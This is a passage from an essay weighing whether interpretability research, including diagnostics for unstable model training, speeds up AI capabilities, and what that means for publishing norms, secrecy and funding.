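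Nate Soares, a safety researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to go further and, with "magic coordination powers", would create a large community whose members share findings freely with each other but not with the rest of the world. Nanda opposed secrecy because the field is still bad at interpretability and needs many more people. Casper thought researchers should often avoid work that is too risky to publish.

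A diagnosis of unstable training would fall on the risky side of Hobbhahn and Chan's line, because it helps people train larger models. But by the earlier estimates, withholding one would probably delay other laboratories by months, or less if they could find a substitute. Publishing norms among safety researchers would have had little effect on the actual cases, because the measurements came from companies trying to train or compress models. One commenter in 2023 guessed that such norms could change the speed of capability progress by about 10%, but the stability cases don't support an effect that large.

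These cases are also a poor reason to cut funding for mechanistic interpretability. According to *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, tens of millions of dollars went into the field, and by 2024 or 2025 its early clarity had given way to confusion. A funder might reasonably hesitate over that confusion, or over Potts's judgement that interpretability has not yet come close to making AI safer. Spillover into capabilities would matter more if the field followed Potts's advice to produce more concrete improvements to models and diversify away from safety. A commenter on the H3 post suggested instead that researchers study what models value, because such findings are less likely to help anyone build a stronger model.

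Companies may keep their interpretability tools private for commercial reasons. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a unique advantage, especially in industries where customers need explanations for decisions. He also urged competitors to invest in it.

Sharing the simple diagnostics from the stability cases would mostly help smaller groups. A company with thousands of processors can write its own logging code or run thirty trials without it. A project as short-staffed as Marin would benefit far more from a ready-made script that reports the largest attention logits in a saved checkpoint.
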